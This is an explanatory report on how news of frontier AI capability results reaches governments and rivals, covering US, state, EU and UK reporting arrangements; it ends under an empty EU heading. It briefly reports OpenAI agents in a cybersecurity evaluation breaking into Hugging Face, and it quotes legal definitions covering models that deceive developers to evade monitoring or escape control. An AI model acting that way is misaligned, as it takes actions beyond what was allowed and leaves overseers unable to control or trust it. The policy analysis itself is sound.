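# How quickly news of frontier AI capability results reaches governments and rivals

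## From a result inside a company to knowledge outside it

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. Each of the few companies that build such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, knows what its newest model can do before anyone else does. A government might find out in a private briefing, and a competitor on the day of release. The delay can last days or many months. A health ministry cannot prepare for a model that is unusually good at breaking into hospital networks until it knows that the model exists. Companies or countries that agree to slow down AI development have a related problem, because each needs to know how far the others have got.

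### The chain of events

A developer first trains a model, using a long computation that turns data into the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. The developer then tests the model, and some tests reveal an ability that no model was known to have. Such a finding is a capability result. The model may have had the ability for some time before testers found it, because testing takes time.

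Staff meanwhile use the model for the company's own coding and research. The developer may brief its home government. Selected partners, such as security firms or large customers, get access. Then the developer announces the model and opens it to everyone, and rivals try to match it.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, published on June 26, 2026, describes most of these steps for one model. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in the model and its safeguards, and showed the US government what the model could do before the launch. At the government's request, it initially gave access only to a small group of partners, whose participation it had disclosed to the government, and planned a general release "in the coming weeks". The announcement does not date the earlier steps, so outsiders cannot tell from it how long OpenAI or the government had known what the model could do.

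A developer may use a model internally and never offer it to the public, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out. A developer's internal capability is what the models it has not released can do, and writers disagree about which of these models count as internally deployed. A common definition includes any model that only the developer can use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition and reserves the term for models that do privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, safety evaluations or maintaining the systems on which the company builds its models. It calls a model that the company merely holds back "unreleased". Either kind can have capabilities that outsiders don't know about. A model in daily use also speeds up work on the developer's next model. For this reason, *Internal Deployment Gaps in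 AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of release, meaning that choices no outsider can examine determine which public systems exist later, and when.

### Three delays on one timeline

An outsider's information lag is the time between a capability result and that outsider learning of it. The deployment lag is the time between a developer's first internal use of a model and the model's release. The imitation lag is the time between a developer's result and a rival matching it.

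An invented example shows how far apart the three can be. Alder and Birch are competing AI developers, and the dates fall in 2027.

| Date | Event | Time since the result |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | Alder finishes training a model | |
| January 11 | Alder's staff start to use the model for coding and research | |
| February 1 | Alder's testers find that the model can take over a simulated water plant without human help, which no model had done | 0 |
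| February 15 | Alder briefs its home government | 2 weeks |
| March 1 | Twenty partner companies get access | 4 weeks |
| March 8 | An informant tells a rival government that Alder has something new in hacking | 5 weeks |
| March 29 | An allied government's testing institute gets access | 8 weeks |
| April 12 | Alder publishes the result and releases the model | 10 weeks |
| October 4 | A model of Birch's passes the same test | 35 weeks |

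Alder's deployment lag is 13 weeks, from January 11 to April 12. The information lag is two weeks for the home government, eight for the ally, and ten for the public and Birch. The imitation lag is 35 weeks, and Birch did not know about the result for the first ten of them.

Each lag can change without the others changing. If Alder had announced the result in the first week of February and still released the model in April, the public would have heard within days, but the deployment lag would still have been 13 weeks. If Alder had never released the model, the deployment lag would have no end, but the home government would still have learned of the result after two weeks. How much warning a government gets therefore depends on its own information lag, and the release date can be a poor guide to that.

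Birch's success can also stay hidden, as happened with a rival's success after OpenAI published the language model GPT-3 in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies from 2022, dates the first better model, DeepMind's Gopher, to December 2020, seven months later. DeepMind described Gopher in a paper only in 2021, about nine months after it could have done so by the study's estimate. Anyone who relied on public news would have overestimated OpenAI's lead. The first model of equal quality that outside researchers could download, Meta's OPT-175B, arrived 23 months after GPT-3, so the imitation lag also depends on the rival.

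Published durations seldom fit these definitions exactly, so their start and end points need checking. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, put internal use before a possible release at "weeks or months". They cite Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, which was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. That period runs from the start of the deployment lag to the end of the public's information lag. Comparisons between released models measure a different gap. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) roughly 8 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on tests with private data, and 4 to 6 months behind on public tests. The closed models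 were already on sale, so these figures exclude the months they had spent inside their developers.

Economists who model the problem sometimes treat two of the lags as one, which keeps the mathematics manageable. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes a game in which two firms develop AI, and each firm's internal progress becomes visible to the other after a fixed delay, at the same moment as it begins to earn money. Fudenberg and Koh mention that an embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside the developer and reports on its unreleased models, could separate the two lags. In the invented example, such a tester could have told Birch about the water plant in February, with the release still set for April.

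### What an outsider can know

An outsider may know that a result exists, that it is real, or how the developer achieved it. These kinds of knowledge spread at different speeds, and an outsider can have one without the others.

Knowing only that a result has been achieved can help others reproduce it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued this about the atomic bomb in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, first published in 1950. He reasoned that a law of nature cannot be kept secret like a document, because anyone with the skill and equipment can investigate it. In his view, uncertainty about whether a problem has a solution is what holds scientists back. Wiener wrote of a scientist who knows that an answer exists, "He is already some fifty per cent of his way toward that answer." He concluded that the only secret about the bomb worth keeping had been that it could be built, and he expected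 others to build one within a few years. The fifty per cent is a figure of speech. The Soviet Union did test a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, but its spies had also obtained design details, so the case cannot show how much it helped to know that a bomb was possible.

GPT-3 gives cleaner evidence, because its spread involved no known spying. Rethink Priorities ranked publicity about the model's abilities first among the things that sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated computing power and free software tools. DeepMind and Google's own laboratories already had the engineers, data and computers, but lacked the insight that such models were so useful. Rethink Priorities estimated that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have needed about six months to make the discovery, with a 90% range of 1 to 18 months. These are one researcher's judgments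 from nine cases, and they apply mainly to rich laboratories. For everyone else the main obstacle was the cost of computing, which knowing about GPT-3 did not help them pay.

Confirming a result takes longer than hearing of it. In the invented example, the rival government hears of the result on March 8 but cannot check it until April 12, so for five weeks it has only a rumor. Rumors about AI deserve some suspicion, since researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described a culture of boasting about capabilities. To confirm a result, an outsider needs access to the model, a tester it trusts, or enough detail to repeat the test. Stolen papers may not be enough. Wiener observed that an enemy cut off from wartime scientists' informal talk could not have evaluated their results, let alone used them.

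The method behind a result is usually the last thing to reach outsiders, if the developer discloses it at all. When OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that they had found weaknesses in internet encryption while testing unreleased models, they published neither their methods nor the exact dates of discovery. A rival can still copy some of a stronger model's abilities without knowing the method through distillation, which means training its own model on the stronger model's answers. This requires access to the stronger model's output, which a rival normally gets only after release.

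### Why the news waits

Commercial secrecy holds back both the model and news of it. A model that can do the work of software engineers helps whoever has it build the next one, and AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* asks why a company would sell that help to its competitors. Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear view in the 2026 interviews, ten expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only four expected a public release. One participant expected companies to train a large model, hold it back for fear of distillation, and sell cheaper models distilled from it. Customers would have to guess the original's abilities from the weaker versions. Interviewees also said that the need to earn money from new abilities, employees who leak milestones, and boasting all work against secrecy.

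Safety testing delays a model's release but need not delay news of what the model can do, because the testing does not prevent a developer from telling a government on the first day. OpenAI reported spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before it released GPT-4. For GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 hours of computing on high-end chips to run automated attacks on its own safeguards.

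Security is a reason to tell fewer people about a result, especially when the result is itself a means of attack. Defenders need time to fix the weaknesses the model can exploit, and theft becomes more likely as more people know. But secrecy can also slow the side that keeps it. Wiener recalled an integral equation that came up in three separate military projects during the Second World War. Because secrecy kept the projects apart, solving it for all of them took the equivalent of three independent discoveries, which wasted six months to a year and probably more.

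Governments ask for delay too. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, a Reuters report from June 2026, says OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called extensive safety testing "not a bad idea" but objected to the government's "picking the customers". Earlier that month, a US export control order had led Anthropic to switch off two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users. Two weeks later, the government let it give Mythos 5 to some trusted US organizations. This kind of government involvement can inform officials sooner while delaying what outsiders learn. Officials saw what GPT-5.6 could do before its launch, but their request kept most outsiders from trying it.

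### Who is waiting

A developer's home government is usually the first outsider to hear of a result. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme under which US developers can offer certain models to the government for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. But the news may reach only a few officials. One agency may know of a result when the hospital regulator does not, though both serve the same government, just as Wiener's three projects all served the same side in the same war.

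Allied governments learn of results later, and partly at the home government's discretion. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relays a report that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners. The UK AI Security Institute is one of the best-established government testing bodies in the field, yet Washington could still delay its access.

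Rival governments cannot expect to be briefed, so they depend on what developers publish, what they can observe from outside, and spies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a tabletop exercise in which players act as governments and AI companies. Stealing model parameters or research secrets was among the most common moves in every game. Players risk less than real officials and so steal more freely, which makes the exercise better evidence of the temptation to steal than of how often such thefts occur.

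Rival developers, domestic and foreign, care most about the method, and they have the staff and computers to act on a hint. The public typically waits longest and gets the least information, although public scrutiny is one of the few things that makes companies fix problems in models they have released. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded from their games that states and the public will constantly be catching up with the previous generation of AI unless governments regulate the rate of progress or invest in anticipating it. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that the further internal models run ahead of public ones, the less able society is to understand the technology and react to it. The worry is a situation like the one in *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario in which only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI progress accelerate sharply, while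 the models on sale to the public are months behind.

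## What developers tell governments, by agreement and by law

A developer's home government learns of a new model early because the developer has agreed to report it or is legally required to. In the United States, the federal government relies on agreements, while California, New York and Illinois have passed laws. The European Union has a law and a code of practice that explains how to comply with it. Each arrangement has its own trigger for required or voluntary reporting, which largely determines how long the government waits.

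### The testing agreements

On August 29, 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under the terms outlined in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive each company's major new models before and after public release, study how to test them, and suggest safety improvements in collaboration with its British counterpart. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could have stopped sharing models without breaking any law.

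The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, its core work hardly changed, and it still tests whether models could help with hacking, biological weapons or chemical weapons. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which means all five of the largest US developers now take part. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*) that the OpenAI and Anthropic deals "reflect updated MOUs". CAISI did not specify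 in its announcement which terms changed.

Developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The versions on sale refuse many dangerous requests, and a tester who gets only refusals cannot tell whether the model lacks an ability or its safeguards are blocking it. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can join in through a task force that CAISI convenes. A result from a Commerce Department test can therefore reach defense or intelligence officials quickly.

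By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. This is good evidence that officials learn about some internal capabilities that the public doesn't know about. It is weaker evidence of how early they learn, because the count includes tests done both before and after release, and NIST's announcement doesn't give the date of each test or a minimum period of access before release. Over the 20 months since the first memoranda, 40 evaluations would average about two a month.

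The route depends on CAISI, a small office with no permanent basis in legislation. Collin Burns lost the job of director after four days in the spring of 2026, reportedly over ties to Anthropic, a former employer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Representative Ro Khanna (2026) noted in a letter to the Commerce Department. In June, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while the White House put a new executive order into effect. On June 26, Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two senior White House officials about the reports. A halt to publication doesn't affect what CAISI itself knows, but Congress, allied governments and the public lose one of their few independent accounts of what new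 models can do.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the new order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to do two things in consultation with other offices.

They had to build a classified benchmarking process that measures AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.

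They also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days;
- help the government choose the "trusted partners" that get the model early.

The order expressly rules out reading any of this as a licensing or approval requirement. It also directs CISA to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Officials who learn of a dangerous ability therefore have instructions to help some of the people it threatens, but the order does not specify how much to tell them.

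In one respect, the order addresses information lag more directly than most other arrangements, because it is triggered by what a model can do. But it covers only hacking. If a developer found that its model was unusually good at designing pathogens, the order would give it no reason to tell the US government, and whether the government found out would depend on the CAISI agreements.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. The article proposes having federally funded research centers check the assessments, since they already hold security clearances and have no financial stake in the outcome. It concedes that an extra assessor would add time.

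### What the 30 days come before

Accounts of the order differ on whether the 30 days of government access come before a model's public release or before its release to trusted partners. Forlini (2026), in the Fortune article *‘Baffling’: White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, put them before public release. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Taft, does the same in its introduction, but its detailed summary puts them before release to trusted partners. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, and the Federation of American Scientists give only the trusted-partner reading.

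The text allows a developer to give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government counts as a trusted partner.

The distinction can add weeks to the government's lead over the public. GPT-5.6 reached its first partners on June 26 and, according to Fortune, the public on July 9, 13 days later. If the government got the model the full 30 days before the partners did, it had the model 43 days before the public.

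The words "up to" set a maximum and no minimum, so a developer that offers two days of access still complies with the order.

An earlier draft allowed 90 days. The White House postponed a signing ceremony planned for May 21 over concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness, according to Taft, and Trump signed the 30-day version 12 days later. Davis Wright Tremaine found no other substantive difference between the two texts. The invented developer Alder finished training on January 4 and gave the model to partners eight weeks later, on March 1. A 30-day review would have fit within those eight weeks without delaying the partners' access, but a full 90-day review starting when training ended would have delayed it until April 4. The shorter period spared developers that kind of delay but reduced the warning the government could get by up to two months.

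### The unpublished framework

The White House told Axios that it had finished the AI framework by the August 1 deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). On August 3, five Democratic senators asked for a public version. Officials went through the framework on August 4 with AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. That day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials did not intend to publish it. It was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

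Outsiders therefore know about the terms from people who attended the meetings. Attendees could not scan or photograph the document, so even the companies are working largely from memory. The attendees' accounts deserve some caution, though several sources agree on the main points.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either condition. One source described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Developers of less advanced models will probably stay outside the framework.

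The framework leaves out open-weight models. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering whether to include them, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* argues that the exclusion will become harder to defend if open models approach the hacking abilities of closed ones. Anyone can test an open-weight model after release, but its developer can no longer withdraw it, so an early look by the government would be more useful than for a model that a company can switch off.

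Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release, instead of at an early stage. This is sensible in one respect, because evaluators may learn little about the version people will use by testing an unfinished model. But by then a developer's staff may have worked with the model for months. If companies follow the advice, the government will first learn of a model near the end of the deployment lag, and may never learn of one that the developer doesn't plan to release. The advice also fits poorly with the order's wording, which places access before the partner stage.

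The scheme is voluntary, but the government can put pressure on developers that refuse. Campus Technology lists procurement, research funding and export controls among the means. Anthropic had already faced export controls in June over Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A developer that expects similar treatment has a reason to brief officials early, even if the framework doesn't require it.

On September 29, the White House added another agreement, the one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred term for AI. Six companies signed it, promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the president described the approach as "self-policing". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the target dates the White House announced after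 a meeting on December 3. The companies are to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by January 31, 2027. None of the listed steps involves reporting to the government what a model can do.

Federal law once required such reports. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute on industrial supply. It required companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model's parameters and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior. Commerce proposed a schedule of quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce had finalized the schedule.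 Since then no federal law has required developers to report new capabilities to the federal government. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would make outside testing mandatory.

### California

California's law is the oldest of the three state laws, and the other two borrow heavily from it. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which the governor signed on September 29, 2025, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which the law calls "large frontier developers", have heavier duties.

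The law creates three reporting duties.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Deploying means making the model available to a third party for use, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Giving a model to CAISI for testing would therefore not trigger the duty, but giving it to 20 companies to use in their work would, even if the general release is still weeks away. Under this law, Alder would have to publish its report by March 1, when its partners get access, and could not wait until April 12. It could still redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and a result about taking over water plants would be an obvious candidate.

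Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months by default or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer sets in writing. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

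This duty covers models that nobody outside the company has used. The state may not read about a result for three months if it comes the day after a summary goes out. If results arrive at random, the average wait is about six weeks, plus the time the developer takes to assess the risk. The summaries need not include results that the developer does not connect to one of the listed dangers.

**An incident report.** Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

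- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

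Three of the four items require harm to have already happened. If spies copied a company's best model, the theft would not count under the first item until somebody was hurt. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No one reported a death, an injury or damage anywhere near a billion dollars, so only the fourth item could have applied, and that would have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI itself. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September 9, concludes that the state laws did not capture the break-in, and also reports that the federal framework has no process for public incident reports.

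The legislature wrote in its findings that it hoped incident reporting would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, but the reporting duty it created usually begins after a capability has done damage.

The reports also travel slowly beyond the office that receives them. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the web page for the state's reporting portal, lists two kinds of submission, incident reports and internal-use summaries. The law exempts both kinds from public records requests and restricts internal-use summaries to staff who need to know. The office may forward incident reports to the federal government but does not have to. From 2027, it will publish an annual report that anonymizes and combines the incident details.

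Employees may be able to report a danger that their company has no duty to disclose. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the law does not require a developer to report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, but does protect certain employees who disclose one to the state attorney general or a federal authority. The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed an alarming ability would have to rely on general whistleblower law.

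### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on December 19, 2025, and a substantially rewritten version on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewritten text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats some of California's statement of purpose word for word.

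The largest practical difference is that New York gives a developer 72 hours to report after determining that an incident has occurred, while California allows 15 days from discovery. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* calls the timelines aggressive. New York's definition of an incident is close to California's, so the shorter deadline still applies only after something has gone badly wrong. The report can be short. IRMI, an insurance research firm, reproduces the four required items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Developers must also send summaries of internal-use risk to the state every three months.

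Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models. It too takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the annual audits begin in 2028. According to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), large developers must regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and must report incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours. The bill text, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, again follows California's definitions, including the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

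Illinois starts counting its deadline earlier than the other two states do. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that the 72 hours begin when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York's wording lets a company finish investigating before its 72 hours begin, and investigating a confusing event could easily take longer than 72 hours.

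### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is the only law discussed here that can require a developer to notify a government before a model is finished. The requirement covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are difficult to measure, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting this condition or of learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the notice can be due while training is still under way. These rules have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

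In a notification, a company tells the Commission that a large model exists or soon will, but it need not describe any particular ability. Companies give more detail if they sign the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which they can do to show that they comply. Signatories promise to give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the European market. They also give the office their safety frameworks, in which they must estimate when they will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. That estimate is the nearest thing in any of these rules to advance warning of a capability, but the company makes it before it knows what the model can do. Several leading developers signed the code, but Meta declined.

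Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code sets deadlines. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. The theft of model parameters counts as a breach even if nobody is hurt. A developer that discovered such a theft could have to report it to the EU within five days without having to report it to California.

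It is uncertain whether these duties cover models used only inside a company. The Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* gives arguments for and against treating internal use as covered. The Commission can also demand documents and access to a model, but it first has to know what to ask about.

### What sets off a report

| Arrangement | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Unreleased models covered? |
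|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (voluntary) | Developer submits a model | None published | CAISI | Yes, if submitted |
| Order 14409 framework (voluntary) | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Access for up to 30 days before partner release | Several federal agencies | Yes, if closed and near release |
| California: public report | Release to a third party | By release | Public | No |
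| California: internal-use summary | Calendar | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| California: incident report | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; police or safety agency if urgent | Yes |
| New York: internal-use summary | Calendar | Every three months | State oversight office | Yes |
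| New York: incident report | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; sooner if danger is imminent | State oversight office | Yes |
| Illinois: internal-use summary | Calendar | Regular intervals | Emergency management agency | Yes |
| Illinois: incident report | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 if danger is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Yes |
| EU: notification | More than 10^25 training operations, in practice | Two weeks | European Commission | Yes, if intended for the EU market |
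| EU code: model report | Release in the EU | By release | AI Office | No |
| EU: incident report | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Disputed |

Ten of these 12 arrangements rest on legislation. Of the ten, four are triggered by an incident, three by a set date, two by a release and one by an amount of computing. None is triggered by a capability result. The EU notification comes closest, because the Act's underlying condition is a model's capabilities, but in practice computing power is used as a proxy for them. The only arrangement triggered by a measured ability, the framework under Order 14409, is voluntary and covers only hacking.

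If all of these rules applied to Alder, the European Commission would hear first, by January 18 at the latest, two weeks after training ended. It would learn that a very large model existed, but nothing about its water-plant ability, which Alder's testers did not discover until February 1. The discovery would not trigger an incident report, since the plant was simulated and nobody was harmed. If Alder judged that the ability added to catastrophic risk, the three states would read about it in their next internal-use summaries, which could arrive any time up to early May. The public report would be due on March 1, perhaps with the passage about the ability blacked out. The federal government might have had the model since January 30 if Alder had volunteered access for the full 30 days before its partner release, in which case officials could have found the ability before Alder did.

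OpenAI and Anthropic also told the US government about the encryption weaknesses they disclosed in December 2026 before they told the public. No state incident rule would have required them to do so, because discovering a weakness does not injure anyone.

Legislators had reasons to avoid capability triggers. California's law requires an annual review of its definitions, which should be simple, let developers determine before training whether the law will apply, and allow outsiders to verify the answer. An amount of computing meets these criteria well, whereas a capability meets them poorly because it becomes apparent only in testing, depends on how hard the testers look, and is difficult for outsiders to check. A duty to report every alarming result would also give companies a reason to run fewer tests. The calendar-based summaries partly avoid that problem because they cover assessments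 a developer already makes under its published safety framework. Requiring the summaries more often would reduce the wait without having to define a capability in law.

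## How news reaches foreign governments

Most frontier developers are American, so the agreements and laws described above mainly inform the US government and a few US states. Other governments need their own routes. Britain relies on developers to give it access voluntarily, the European Union has legal powers over companies that sell in Europe, and China mostly waits for publication. The US government can obstruct the British and European routes, and did so in 2026. When a Chinese company makes an advance, the US government must also learn of it from outside.

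### Britain's early access

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cannot require developers to give it access to their models. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* describes voluntary agreements under which the major developers let it test models before deployment. UK AISI also signed a memorandum with its US counterpart, and in late 2024 the two published joint tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1. Joint testing can let officials in both countries learn what a model does at about the same time. Everyone else waited for the reports, which UK AISI published 28 days after the Claude model's release and 13 days after o1's.

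Developers and the institute rarely disclose how long before release testing starts. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) is one of the few sources to give even a rough timeframe, placing British testing of Fable 5's safeguards "in the weeks leading up to" the launch on June 9, 2026. For most other models, the public record shows only whether the institute had access.

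| Model | Release | UK AISI access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | October 22, 2024 | Yes, jointly with the US |
| OpenAI o1 | December 5, 2024 | Yes, jointly with the US |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026, to selected partners | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | Yes, for some weeks |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 1, 2026, to approved partners | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early September 2026 | Yes |
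| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | September 22, 2026 | Reportedly held back |

Mythos 5.1 was the first major model that a developer withheld from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organizations were given access. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee chair that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for this, but that was unconfirmed, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the *Financial Times* report. Anthropic said only that it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad.

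The evidence of American involvement is better for the models of September 22. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* relays a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked both companies to keep the models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". The institute had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier. Both can be true if American testers finished with Astra early enough for the British institute to test it before release.

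If an ally tests a model after the US does, it still gets early warning unless the model is released before the ally's turn. In the invented example, the allied institute gets Alder's model on March 29, eight weeks after the result and two weeks before the public. If US testing had continued until the release on April 12, the ally would have learned of the result when the public did.

On October 12, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that the institute will keep its early access. Narayan did not list all the models, so it is unclear whether the institute had received Opus 5.5 or the two new GPT-6 models. By then they had been out for 20 days. Asked how secure the access was, he said that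 a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Critics disagree about what Britain should do. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argues that an institute that depends on companies volunteering "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British law could pressure companies that want to sell in Britain, but it could not stop Washington from forbidding them to comply. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that Britain should not base its strategy on the institute's access beyond the next two years. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the Americans would also lose out if that access ended, because he believes the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI.

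Britain can also learn of a result from the US government. In December 2026, the US briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency on the encryption weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic had found. Britain does not need access to the model to learn of results this way, but Washington chooses what to share and when.

### The EU's power to demand access

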